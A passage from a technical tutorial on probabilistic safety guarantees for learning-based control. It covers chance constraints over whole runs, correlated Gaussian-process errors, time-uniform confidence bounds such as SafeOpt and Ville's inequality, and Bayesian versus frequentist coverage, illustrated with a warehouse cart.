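$$\Pr[\text{all } T \text{ stops within the limits}] \ge (1-\delta)^T$$

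which is 7.7% for 50 moves. The calculation doesn't assume independence, because each factor already takes the current state into account. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* also derives a lower limit for a run of H steps from a one-step condition of this kind. If the planner uses its full 5% on every move, the probability of a clean run is exactly 7.7%.

A planner is likely to use the risk it is allowed, because taking risks usually saves time or energy. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one action has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time, while the other has no cost and is never safe. If the required safety is 25%, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action with equal probability. In the paper's simulation of a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability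 of 60%, the standard controller sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. When Schmid and colleagues changed the objective to count only the costs of safe runs, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. With the standard objective, then, minimizing cost can push the probability of failure up to the limit δ.

Planning further ahead does not solve the problem. If each plan covers ten moves and has a total budget of 5%, the planner may assign all of it to the first move, carry out that move, and start the next plan with a new 5%. After 50 moves the chance of a violation can again be 92.3%, although every plan satisfied a joint constraint over its ten moves. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that repeated replanning makes it difficult to work out the actual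 violation probability of the path the controller takes.

One remedy, used in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025), is to require each new plan to be at least as likely to satisfy each future constraint as the old plan is now, given the disturbances so far. A bad gust may cut the old plan's chance of meeting a later limit to 70%, and the new plan then only has to match that. After a calm start, it may have to match 99%. Averaged over all disturbances, the probability of satisfying the constraints at each step stays at or above its original level, which gives a per-step guarantee as seen from the start of the run.

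The same averaging works for the whole run if each new plan must match the old plan's chance of finishing the entire mission without a violation. Every plan then has to extend to the end of the mission, so the horizon shrinks as the run goes on. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) uses shrinking horizons to preserve such a constraint. After a first violation the run has already failed, so the constraint no longer limits further violations.

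### Runs without an end

A warehouse cart has no last move, and over unlimited time even a very small risk per step can be fatal. If the next move has a probability of at least p of causing a violation, whatever has happened before, then

$$\Pr[\text{no violation in } T \text{ steps}] \le (1-p)^T$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero. With p = 0.1%, the cart is more likely than not to have crossed the line after 693 moves. With p at one in a million, this takes about 693,000 moves. If the draughts are normally distributed, no fixed margin makes p zero. A whole-trajectory guarantee without an end date therefore needs something that either removes the risk or makes it fade. SafeMPC can have one because it has no random disturbances during operation.

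Cordiano and colleagues work out how fast the risk has to fade. They split the event "a violation at some time" according to when the first violation occurs. A run can have only one first violation, so these events don't overlap, and the sum is exact instead of an upper limit:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr[\text{first violation at } t] = \Pr[\text{a violation at some time}]$$

The constraint holds if and only if this sum is at most δ, so the terms have to approach zero quickly enough.

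This can happen even when the noise has no maximum. Suppose the mean squared distance from a resting point shrinks by a factor ρ at each step, so that it is at most cρᵗ times the squared starting distance. If a violation requires a squared distance of at least a, the total risk over all time is at most

$$\frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a(1-\rho)}$$

With c = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a cart that starts 10 cm from its resting point and has 1 m of room has at most a 2% risk of ever running out of room. Cordiano and colleagues mention that such a bound is possible when the noise is proportional to the distance from the resting point or dies out over time, but a draught of constant strength does neither. Their controller also requires the distribution of the disturbances to be known, and for continuous states it approximates the solution with a learned function. They prove that the solution is continuous enough for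 an accurate neural network to exist, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) covers disturbances that are bounded but don't fade. It proves that some starting state has a positive chance of staying within the safety limits forever if and only if those limits contain a robust invariant set, a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are known and continuous, and that disturbances are drawn independently from one distribution. It also assumes that the possible disturbances form a known, closed and bounded set, and that every part of this set has a positive probability.

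The geometric formula above helps to explain why. If there is no such region, then from every permitted state some sequence of disturbances takes the system outside the limits. These sequences have a positive probability, and because the sets are bounded and closed, the same number of steps and the same minimum probability of leaving apply to all states. The system therefore faces at least this risk repeatedly and eventually leaves. The fading noise of Cordiano and colleagues is consistent with this, although the theorem does not cover it. Their noise is proportional to the distance from the resting point, so it vanishes there, and the point itself is a region that the system never leaves.

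Wu and colleagues use their theorem to reduce safety over infinite time to a finite-time problem. They first compute a robust invariant set. Then they use sampled disturbances to certify starting states from which the system is likely to reach that set in finite time without a violation on the way. The result contains two nested probabilities, which are not interchangeable. With a chosen confidence over the samples, say 99%, the system has at least a certain probability, say 95%, of staying safe forever from every certified state.

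### One unknown function, many steps

If the engineer doesn't know the model exactly, the model's errors at successive steps come from a single unknown function and may be strongly correlated. Many methods for predicting several steps ahead with a GP ignore this correlation. They compute the uncertainty after one step, treat it as the uncertainty about a new starting point, and apply the GP again as if its next error were independent of the previous ones.

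Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, illustrate the mistake with the system

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + w_k$$

where w_k is new noise at each step and θ is an unknown offset. In one version, nature draws θ once and keeps it. In the other, it draws a new θ at every step. The constant offset resembles a GP with a long length scale, whose error is nearly the same at all nearby states, and the changing offset resembles one with a very short length scale. For any single input, both GPs give the same mean and the same standard deviation, so a method that treats the steps as independent cannot distinguish them.

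But their paths are very different. A constant offset always pushes in the same direction and eventually moves the state by θ/(1 − 0.95) = 20θ. If θ and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the state's long-run standard deviation is 20.3 with a constant offset and 4.5 with a changing one. Suppose a designer assumes independence and sets a margin of 1.645 × 4.5 to allow a 5% violation rate. If the offset is constant, the violation rate at each late step will be about 36%.

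Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, find a similar error in continuous time, where it gets worse as the computation gets finer. Their example is the equation dx/dt = −ax + B, with a known a and an unknown constant B that has variance b. The state settles at B/a, so its true long-run variance is b/a². If a method takes steps of length h and treats the model's error as independent at each one, it arrives at

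$$\frac{b}{a^2}\cdot\frac{ah}{2-ah}$$

The variance calculated by assuming independent errors is 5.3% of the true variance for ah = 0.1 and 0.5% for ah = 0.01. Shorter steps worsen the underestimate because the calculation assumes more independent errors that cancel each other out, but the machine's actual errors don't cancel.

Assuming independence can also be pessimistic. If the coefficient in the first example were −0.95 instead of 0.95, the effects of a constant offset would alternate in sign and largely cancel. Its long-run effect would be only θ/1.95, far less than that of an offset that changes independently at each step. Whether the assumption is optimistic or pessimistic depends on the system, so a fixed safety factor can't reliably correct for it.

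Better methods keep the correlation. Hewing and colleagues draw one path at a time. After drawing a value of the function at one state, they add it to the GP's data before drawing the next, so that all values on the path belong to the same function. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps. They also propose a faster approximation around the mean path, which is almost perfect for the constant offset but has significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplies the state. Ridderbusch and colleagues replace the GP with a series of linear pieces and track how the state depends on earlier states. In a nonlinear test, their method agreed well with sampled paths but still slightly underestimated the spread. Near an unstable point, where the sampled paths split towards two resting points, it captured only one of the two groups of paths.

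Correlation also affects how the risks at single steps combine into the risk of the whole run. When a single θ causes all the violations, a run with one violation tends to have many, so adding up the violation probabilities of 50 steps greatly overstates the run's risk. Assuming independence can therefore understate the risk at each step, and multiplying or adding over the steps can then overstate the run's risk relative to those per-step values. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. An error bound that covers the unknown function at all inputs at once avoids both, because it needs no assumption about how errors at successive states are related.

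### Limits on averages

In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards and costs, designers often express safety as a limit on the expected total cost of a run. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, note that such limits are mathematically convenient but do not directly control how often rare, very costly runs occur.

What they do imply follows from Markov's inequality. For any quantity N that is never negative, Pr[N ≥ a] is at most E[N]/a, where E[N] is its expected value. Let N be the number of steps in a run that violate a constraint, and set a = 1. Since N is also at most T, the probability of a violation lies between two limits:

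$$\frac{E[N]}{T} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{at least one violation}] \;\le\; E[N]$$

A limit of 0.05 expected violations per run is therefore a whole-trajectory guarantee at 95%. This is the union bound again, because E[N] is the sum of every step's violation probability. It explains why Börve and colleagues, for their planner with a limit on the sum, report 0.0499 expected violations per run, right at the permitted level, but a violation in only 1.72% of runs.

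Looser limits guarantee much less. If a cart may have 0.5 expected violations in 50 steps, half of its runs could contain one violation each, or 1% of its runs could violate the constraint at every step. If the limit is one expected violation, every run may contain one. The same applies to limits on expected severity. If the average damage per run is at most €100, Markov's inequality only shows that at most 10% of runs cause €1,000 or more. To guarantee that at most 5% of runs reach €100, the designer must limit the average to €5.

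Discounting weakens the conclusion further. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. A violation at or before step T then adds at least γᵀ to the total, and Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\text{a violation by step } T] \le \frac{E[\text{discounted number of violations}]}{\gamma^T}$$

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.05, the chance of a violation is at most 8.3% over 50 steps. Over 500 steps the formula gives 7.6, which is not a useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

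Lu and Yi constrain the probability itself, requiring the discounted cost of a run to stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method adds the remaining cost allowance to the state to compute the probability of exceeding the threshold backwards, one step at a time. How much this guarantees depends on the threshold. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per violation, a run that stays below a threshold of 0.5 has no violation in the first 68 steps, but it can have one later.

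## Error bounds that stay valid while the model is updated

SafeMPC's proof requires an error bound that holds for every model the controller will ever fit. Many error bounds assume that the engineer chooses all the inputs in advance and fits one model. But a controller that refits after each measurement, and uses the result to choose its next input, relies on many intervals instead of one, and the noise in its early measurements influences where it takes later ones.

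Either change can break a 95% bound. For the first, suppose the engineer keeps repeating one command and the measurement noise is normal with a standard deviation of 5 cm. After each run, the engineer computes the usual 95% interval for the true stopping point by taking the average of the n runs so far plus or minus 1.96 × 5/√n cm. Each individual interval has a 5% chance of missing the true stopping point. The chance that at least one interval misses is 19% over the first 10 runs and 37% over the first 100, and it approaches 100% as the runs continue.

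The second problem comes from how noise enters the GP's mean. At any input, μ is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weights depend on where the engineer measured but not on the measured values. If the engineer chose the inputs beforehand, the weights are constants and the noise in the sum has a known spread. If early noise affects later inputs, it affects the weights too, and the errors can be biased in one direction.

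Suppose the physics model is exactly right about some command, so that g is zero there. The engineer tries the command once. If the cart seems to stop short of the prediction, the engineer moves on to other commands. If it seems to overshoot, the engineer repeats the run and averages the two readings. This leaves short first readings unchanged but tends to pull long ones back toward the prediction. On average, the estimate ends up 1 cm short of the true stopping point, which is the dangerous direction.

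Some automatic rules for choosing inputs don't have this effect. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) points out that σ doesn't depend on the measured values, so a rule that always measures where σ is largest picks the same inputs whatever the results. The engineer could list them all before the first run. But a controller that has to stay safe can't just follow such a list, because it needs its measurements to determine which inputs are safe to try.

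### SafeOpt, step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm for this situation. SafeOpt searches for the input that maximizes an unknown function f, and it must never try an input where f is below a threshold h. One of the paper's applications is choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could hurt them.

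Suppose the cart has a brake dial with 20 positions. Let f be the clearance in centimetres between the stopped cart and the wall, with h = 0. With too little pressure, the cart stops late, and with too much, the wheels slide, so the best position is somewhere in between. The engineer knows that position 4 is safe and that f changes by at most L = 5 cm from one position to the next. Each round of SafeOpt then goes as follows.

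1. **Interval.** For each position x, the algorithm computes the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) from the current model. At position 4 this might be 20 ± 6 cm.
2. **Intersection.** It intersects the new interval with all earlier intervals for that position. The lower end of what remains is the lower bound ℓ(x), here 14 cm.
3. **Safe set.** It certifies every position x′ for which ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h for some x that is already in the safe set. From 14 cm at position 4, two steps in either direction leave 4 cm and three steps leave −1 cm, so positions 2 to 6 are safe.
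4. **Next query.** Among the safe positions, it considers those that could still be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set if the result were as good as the upper bound allows. It tries the one with the widest interval.
5. **Update.** It adds the measurement to the data and refits the GP.

The measured clearances determine which positions qualify in step 4, so the inputs depend on past noise. The intersection in step 2 ensures that lower bounds never fall and the safe set never shrinks, which makes the algorithm easier to analyse but also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose the true clearance at position 4 is 8 cm and the interval from 14 to 26 cm happened to miss it. A later, correct interval from 5 to 15 cm doesn't fix the mistake, because the intersection runs from 14 to 15 cm and still excludes 8 cm. Position 6 stays certified, although its clearance could be −2 cm if the clearance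 at position 4 is 8 cm.

The intersection contains the truth only if every interval in it does. If each of k intervals Q₁, …, Q_k is valid only by itself, with failure probability δ, the union bound gives

$$\Pr\left[f(x) \notin Q_1 \cap \dots \cap Q_k\right] \le k\delta$$

and the probability actually reaches kδ if no two intervals fail in the same run. The averages from the repeated command did better, with 19% instead of 50% after ten intervals, because successive averages share most of their data. An engineer can't count on that in general.

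Sui and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals for all positions in all rounds contain the true values. If they all do, the slope limit L is correct and the start is safe, then every position SafeOpt tries is safe, and it eventually recommends a position close to the best one it can safely reach.

### Dividing δ among infinitely many rounds

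One way to get such a time-uniform bound is to give each round a share of δ, with shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2} = \delta$$

For δ = 5%, the first round gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. Srinivas and colleagues use these shares for a function drawn from the GP prior, on a finite set D of inputs. They divide each round's share equally among the |D| inputs and arrive at

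$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\,\delta}}$$

For 20 inputs, β is 3.6 in the first round, 4.7 in the tenth, 6.4 in the thousandth and 8.3 in the millionth. β grows surprisingly slowly for a guarantee that covers an infinite horizon, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off quickly.

The factor |D| is needed for the bound to hold at all inputs. Srinivas and colleagues can drop it if the bound only has to hold at the input the algorithm picks in each round, and this lowers β in the tenth round from 4.7 to 4.0. SafeOpt can't use the lower value, because it certifies positions from the bounds at their neighbours.

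Adaptive inputs cost nothing in this formula. If the function really comes from the prior, then after any data its value at x is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), however the algorithm chose its inputs. For a fixed function this argument isn't available. The union bound still deals with the number of rounds, but the bound for each single round has to tolerate inputs that depend on noise. Srinivas and colleagues manage this with a concentration inequality for martingales, which are processes whose expected next value equals their current value. For noise with a known maximum they obtain

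$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$$

where B and γ_t are the norm limit and the information term from SafeMPC's β. This is the formula in SafeOpt's safety theorem. For the cart's six runs, with B = 1, noise of at most 5 cm and a wide range of possible commands, it gives a β of about 450. With σ = 2 cm the error bound is then 9 m, on a track 1 m long.

### One event for all rounds

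Treating the whole run as one process, instead of adding up the failure probabilities of each round, gives a much smaller β. The argument is easiest to follow when the engineer repeats a single command. Suppose the tails of the noise are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Let ε₁, ε₂, … be the noise values divided by R, and let S_t be the sum of the first t of them.

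1. Pick a number a and define M_t = exp(aS_t − a²t/2). This process starts at 1 and is never negative. Whatever has happened so far, the limit on the noise ensures that its expected next value is at most its current value. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and a gambler's fortune in a game without favourable odds is the standard example.
2. Apply Ville's inequality. For a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative,

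$$\Pr\left[M_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t\right] \le \delta$$

   A gambler who starts with €1 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever holding €20, no matter how long the game lasts. To prove this, let the gambler quit on reaching €20. The expected fortune is still at most €1, and Markov's inequality does the rest.
3. Remove the dependence on a. A large a detects large errors early, and a small a detects small errors late. Averaging M_t over a normal distribution for a, with mean 0 and variance v, gives another supermartingale:

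$$\bar M_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+vt}}\exp\left(\frac{v\,S_t^2}{2(1+vt)}\right)$$

4. Solve for S_t. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

$$|S_t| \le \sqrt{\frac{2(1+vt)}{v}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{1+vt}}{\delta}}$$

With noise of 5 cm, δ = 5% and v = 4, the average of the readings is within these distances of the truth:

| Number of runs | Valid for this number only | Valid for all numbers, union bound | Valid for all numbers, Ville's inequality |
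|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 cm | 10.8 cm | 15.4 cm |
| 6 | 4.0 cm | 6.8 cm | 6.3 cm |
| 100 | 0.98 cm | 2.3 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 10,000 | 0.10 cm | 0.31 cm | 0.20 cm |

The union bound is narrower than the supermartingale bound for the first few runs and wider afterwards. The supermartingale's bigger advantage is that step 1 never requires the inputs to be independent of past noise.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, extended the argument from one number to a function. Instead of *a*, they draw a random function from a GP and use its value at each round's input. The controller may choose each input by any rule, because it chooses before that round's noise arrives. Averaging over the random function replaces 1 + vt with the determinant of a matrix built from the kernel.

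The resulting event limits the size of the entire noise vector, measured in a way that depends on the inputs. When this single event holds, the error bound follows by algebra alone at every input and in every round. The noise contributes at most a common factor times σ(z), and the function's complexity contributes at most B·σ(z).

### Two formulas for β

Chowdhury and Gopalan obtain

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

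for the model after n measurements, in units that make λ equal to 1 or very slightly more. The version that Koller and colleagues use for SafeMPC has the same form with larger constants. A second formula goes back to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013:

$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + K_n/\lambda^2\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

In both formulas, the designer must supply the norm limit B. R describes the true noise, while λ is the noise level the GP assumes, and the two need not be equal. The bounds depend on the failure probability only through a logarithm, so making it smaller widens them only modestly.

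The formulas differ mainly in how they measure information. The first uses γ_n, which is half of the largest log-determinant that any n inputs could have produced, while the second uses the log-determinant for the inputs that the controller actually used. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues judged the second formula superior and noted that machine learning researchers rarely use it. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues had explained that β can legitimately depend on the data in control because the controller needs β only after collecting the data. However, the designer can't tell beforehand how wide the bound will be.

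The cart's six runs at one command have a log-determinant of ln 25 = 3.2. With B = 1, R = λ = 5 cm and δ = 5%, Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gives

$$\beta = 1 + \sqrt{3.2 + 6.0} = 4.0$$

The largest possible log-determinant for six runs is 9.7, for six commands so far apart that the kernel treats them as unrelated. Half of this is γ = 4.8, which the first formula needs. At σ = 2 cm the results are:

| Bound | Valid for | β | Error bound |
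|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | One input, one dataset | 3.7 | 7.4 cm |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | All inputs, all updates | 4.0 | 8.1 cm |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | All inputs, all updates | 5.2 | 10.4 cm |
| Srinivas and colleagues, fixed function | All inputs, all updates | 450 | 9 m |

Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% would raise Abbasi-Yadkori's β from 4.0 to 5.1. All four values are larger than the β = 2 that gave the cart its 4 cm margin, and these theorems do not support a constant β of 2.

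The formulas diverge as data accumulate. Abbasi-Yadkori's β is 4.4 after 60 runs at the same command and 11.1 after 60 runs at unrelated commands. Chowdhury and Gopalan's β is 11.2 in both cases, because γ is always calculated for the most informative inputs.

### What adaptive inputs cost

The first row of the table uses a result that Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, set beside the adaptive bounds. If the inputs don't depend on the noise, then at any one input chosen in advance

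$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$$

is enough, and this doesn't grow with the amount of data. The cart's β would still be 3.7 after 60 runs at unrelated commands, compared with 11.1 for adaptive inputs. Extending the bound to all inputs at once adds only a term of order d ln n under the square root, where d is the number of input dimensions. For adaptive inputs, the known bounds have γ_n in that place. For the Matérn kernels, a popular family for rougher functions, γ_n can grow like a power of n.

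Vakili and colleagues asked how fast β has to grow in the adaptive case, and whether the factor √γ_n could be removed up to logarithmic factors. They expected that it could. They thought the obstacle was probably the proof technique, and that the bound for adaptive inputs would be nearly as narrow as the one for fixed inputs.

*A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) shows that this hope fails in continuous time, where measurements arrive as an unbroken stream. Under the first of its two hypotheses, the function is zero everywhere. Under the second, one part of the input has an effect of exactly 1, and the rest has an unknown random effect. At each moment, Lattimore sets the part with the known effect to cancel the current best estimate of the rest's contribution. The second hypothesis then also predicts zero, so the odds between the two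 stay at 50:50 forever.

Two theorems follow from this idea. The first covers every method of estimating the effect, not only GPs, and gives the smallest achievable squared error relative to the model's predicted variance. This ratio stays bounded when the inputs are fixed, but it can grow as fast as the log-determinant with Lattimore's inputs. The second theorem covers the GP's mean for one particular kernel when the true function is zero. In that case, the expected squared ratio grows at least like √n, which matches the known upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Both theorems require continuous time, and in the second the permitted range of the adaptive input also grows with n.

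Lattimore had only simulations for ordinary, separate measurements. In one, the regression received 100,000 measurements of pure noise, and across 1,000 repetitions its estimates of the effect clustered around 1, although the true value was 0.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, settled the original question in November 2026. They work with separate measurements on a fixed two-dimensional domain, and their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in one coordinate and a periodic kernel in the other. The second coordinate follows a schedule fixed in advance, while the first depends on past noise. For every sufficiently large n, they prove that with probability at least 6/11 the GP's error at one point, chosen before any data, satisfies

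$$\frac{|f(x_0)-\mu_n(x_0)|}{\sigma_n(x_0)} \ge c\left(B + \frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{\gamma_n}\right)$$

where the constant c depends only on the smoothness of the periodic part. Any β that covers this case with a failure probability of 50% or less must therefore be at least as large as the right-hand side. Together with the known upper bound, this determines the necessary β for their kernel up to a constant factor. In one instance γ_n grows like √n, so β doubles whenever the amount of data grows sixteenfold.

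It would be natural to think that √γ_n is the price of covering all inputs at once. Their theorem rules this out, because the error is already that large at a single point. Up to constant factors, the part of β that comes from noise, in multiples of R/λ, is:

| How the inputs arise | Valid at one input chosen in advance | Valid at all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the measurements | √ln(1/δ) | √(d ln n + ln(1/δ)) |
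| Chosen from earlier results, worst kernel and worst rule | √(γ_n + ln(1/δ)) | √(γ_n + ln(1/δ)) |

The worst case may be far from what a real controller does. Both papers use inputs designed to mislead the regression, and SafeOpt's selection rule does not aim for such inputs. Hu and Simchi-Levi also leave open whether a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel alone can produce the same effect, and whether intervals not of the form μ ± βσ could be narrower. The √γ_n factor matters less for the squared-exponential kernel, since γ_n grows only like a power of ln n. But no theorem that allows any kernel and any rule for choosing inputs can give a bound without √γ_n.

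A designer can avoid the looser error bound that adaptively chosen inputs require by restricting how inputs are chosen. Vakili and colleagues describe a method by Li and Scarlett that collects data in batches and uses the bound for fixed inputs within each batch. The method has to refit the model from scratch using only the current batch, so that no fit mixes data from before and after a decision.

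Whether this helps depends on how much data the restarts discard. Suppose the engineer makes three runs at each of 20 unrelated commands and wants a bound for all 20. If the engineer fixes all 60 runs in advance, the bound is 12.9 cm. With three batches of 20 runs and a restart before each, it is 22.1 cm, because each model uses only a third of the data. With fully adaptive inputs and Abbasi-Yadkori's formula, it is 23.8 cm. To get the 12.9 cm bound, the engineer has to commit to all 20 commands before the first run, which is reasonable only if the engineer already knows they are all safe.

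## Probability over the data or over the unknown function

Two kinds of theorem bound |g − μ| by βσ with probability at least 1 − δ. One takes the probability over unknown functions g drawn from the GP prior, while the other takes it over the data for a fixed g, so an engineer who has one kind of theorem can't make the claims that the other supports. Using earlier measurements to choose where to measure next doesn't raise β if g is drawn from the prior, but it can raise β considerably if g is fixed.

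### Two theorems side by side

Srinivas and colleagues prove a theorem of each kind in the same paper. Write E(g) for the event that the error bound holds at every input when the true function is g. Leaving aside updates of the model, the theorem for a fixed function has the form

$$\text{for every } g \text{ with } \|g\|_k \le B:\quad \Pr_{\text{noise}}\left[E(g)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

and the theorem for a random function has the form

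$$\Pr_{g \sim \text{GP},\ \text{noise}}\left[E(g)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

| | Fixed function | Function drawn from the GP |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Noise | Function and noise |
| Assumption about g | Norm at most B | Draw from a GP with a known kernel |
| Assumption about the noise | Mean zero whatever came before, known maximum | Independent, normal, known variance |
| What 95% means before the data | At least 95% of datasets, for each permitted function | At least 95% of pairs of function and dataset |
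| What 95% means after the data | Nothing about this dataset in particular | At least 95% given this dataset |

Suppose the engineer has one cart and six trial runs. By the first theorem, if this cart's g has a norm of at most B, the method produces a false bound in at most 5% of repetitions of the six runs. This is a guarantee of frequentist coverage, which is how often a set contains a fixed unknown truth over repeated draws of the data. It holds for any brakes within the norm limit, but it doesn't give the probability that the one bound the engineer now has is true.

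Under the second theorem, the bound holds for this cart with 95% probability, given the prior and these six measurements. This is Bayesian credibility, the probability that the truth lies in a set, given the prior and the observed data. Most people want this kind of statement. However, the 95% is an average over all the brakes possible under the prior, and the probability for the brakes actually on the cart may be much lower.

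### A single unknown number

How much lower is easy to calculate when the unknown is one number instead of a function. Suppose carts differ only in a constant offset θ, the distance by which a cart overshoots its predicted stopping point, in units of 5 cm. The prior for θ is N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The engineer makes one run and measures y = θ + ε, where the noise ε is also N(0,1). Given y, the offset is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so the 95% credible interval is

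$$\frac{y}{2} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12} \;=\; \frac{y}{2} \pm 1.39$$

or about 7 cm either way. The estimate is only half the measurement because the prior pulls it towards zero.

Now fix θ and repeat the run many times. The error of the estimate is θ − y/2 = (θ − ε)/2, so the interval contains θ exactly when ε is within 2.77 of θ. The probability of that depends on θ:

| True offset θ | In centimetres | Coverage of the 95% interval | Share of carts at least this far from zero |
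|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 96% | 32% |
| 2 | 10 | 78% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 15 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 20 | 11% | 0.006% |

If θ also varies according to the prior, ε − θ has a variance of 2 and stays within 1.96√2 ≈ 2.77 of zero with a probability of exactly 95%. The credible interval therefore has 95% coverage on average over carts, but coverage is higher for carts with typical offsets and lower for carts with unusual ones. About three quarters of carts have coverage of at least 95%. The 4.6% of carts with an offset beyond 10 cm account for about a third of all failures.

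For a cart that overshoots by 15 cm, the estimate averages 7.5 cm, and nearly every interval that misses the true overshoot lies entirely below it. The planner then underestimates how far the cart will travel before stopping, which is dangerous if there is a wall ahead.

The engineer could ignore the prior and use y ± 1.96, which covers 95% for every θ but is 41% wider than the interval that uses the prior. Given a particular measurement, though, the probability that θ lies in this wider interval can be far below 95%. If the engineer measures y = 4, the prior and the measurement together put θ near 2, and the probability that θ lies between 2.04 and 5.96 is only 48%. So neither 95% coverage nor 95% credibility guarantees the other.

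A norm limit leads to a third interval. In this small model, the RKHS norm of θ is |θ|. To keep the centre at y/2 and still cover at least 95% for every θ with |θ| ≤ B, the half-width has to be (B + 1.645)/2. With B = 3 that is 2.32, so β rises from 1.96 to 3.3. The B in the fixed-function formulas for β likewise widens the interval to allow for the pull of the estimate towards zero.

For one number, the interval y ± 1.96 requires neither a prior nor a norm limit. An interval for a function needs an assumption of this kind, because six runs at one command give no information about another command unless some assumption connects the two.

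### Functions drawn from the GP have an infinite norm

With the usual kernels, no norm limit B is large enough to cover almost every function the GP might produce, so the norm limit can't be treated as a slightly stricter version of the prior. A limit can cover almost every case when the unknown is a single number, since |θ| is below 3 for 99.7% of carts.

Kanagawa and colleagues explain this by writing functions as sums of basic shapes e₁, e₂, …, which in typical cases are waves of rising frequency and shrinking height. For a function in the kernel's RKHS,

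$$g = \sum_i a_i e_i, \qquad \|g\|_k^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 < \infty$$

A function drawn from the GP uses the same shapes, but its coefficients are independent N(0,1) numbers. Each squared coefficient is 1 on average, so the norm is about 10 for the first 100 terms, about 100 for the first 10,000, and grows without bound as more terms are added. A function in the RKHS has a finite norm, so its coefficients must shrink toward zero, which independent draws from one distribution don't do.

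A 1973 theorem by Driscoll, which Kanagawa and colleagues restate in a more general form, implies that a GP's draws lie in a given RKHS with probability either zero or one. For the RKHS of the GP's own kernel, the probability is zero whenever that space is infinite-dimensional. *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?* (2024) concludes that the process's own RKHS contains its draws "in basically no situation of interest". The exceptions are kernels with a finite-dimensional RKHS, such as a linear kernel, whose draws are straight lines with random slopes.

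The difference between functions drawn from the Gaussian process and functions in the RKHS may not be visible in a plot. Srinivas and colleagues note that with the squared-exponential kernel, even the drawn functions are differentiable to any order. They are rougher than the RKHS functions only in that their high-frequency components decay more slowly.

A computer evaluates a function at only finitely many inputs, where every norm is finite, but the norm of a function drawn from the GP typically grows with the number of inputs. If the engineer draws values from the GP at the 20 positions of the cart's brake dial, the smallest-norm function through those values has a squared norm that follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, whatever the kernel. The norm is therefore typically about 4.5, and on a dial with 1,000 positions it is about 32. The cart calculations assumed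 a norm of at most B = 1. A draw from the GP prior on the 20-position dial would meet that limit with a probability of about two in ten billion, so an engineer who believes the prior can hardly believe the limit too.

So neither theorem implies the other. The fixed-function theorem doesn't cover functions drawn from the GP, because they violate its condition with probability one. The RKHS has probability zero under the prior, so the random-function theorem would hold even if the error bound failed for every function in the RKHS. Srinivas and colleagues point out that neither of their results encompasses the other.

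A designer could connect the two through a larger RKHS. By Driscoll's theorem, the squared norms of the shapes e₁, e₂, …, measured in the larger space, must have a finite sum. A drawn function then has a finite but random norm in that space. The designer could look for a limit that this norm exceeds with only 1% probability, and add the 1% to δ. But the regression and β would both have to use the larger space's kernel instead of the original one.

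### When credible sets have coverage

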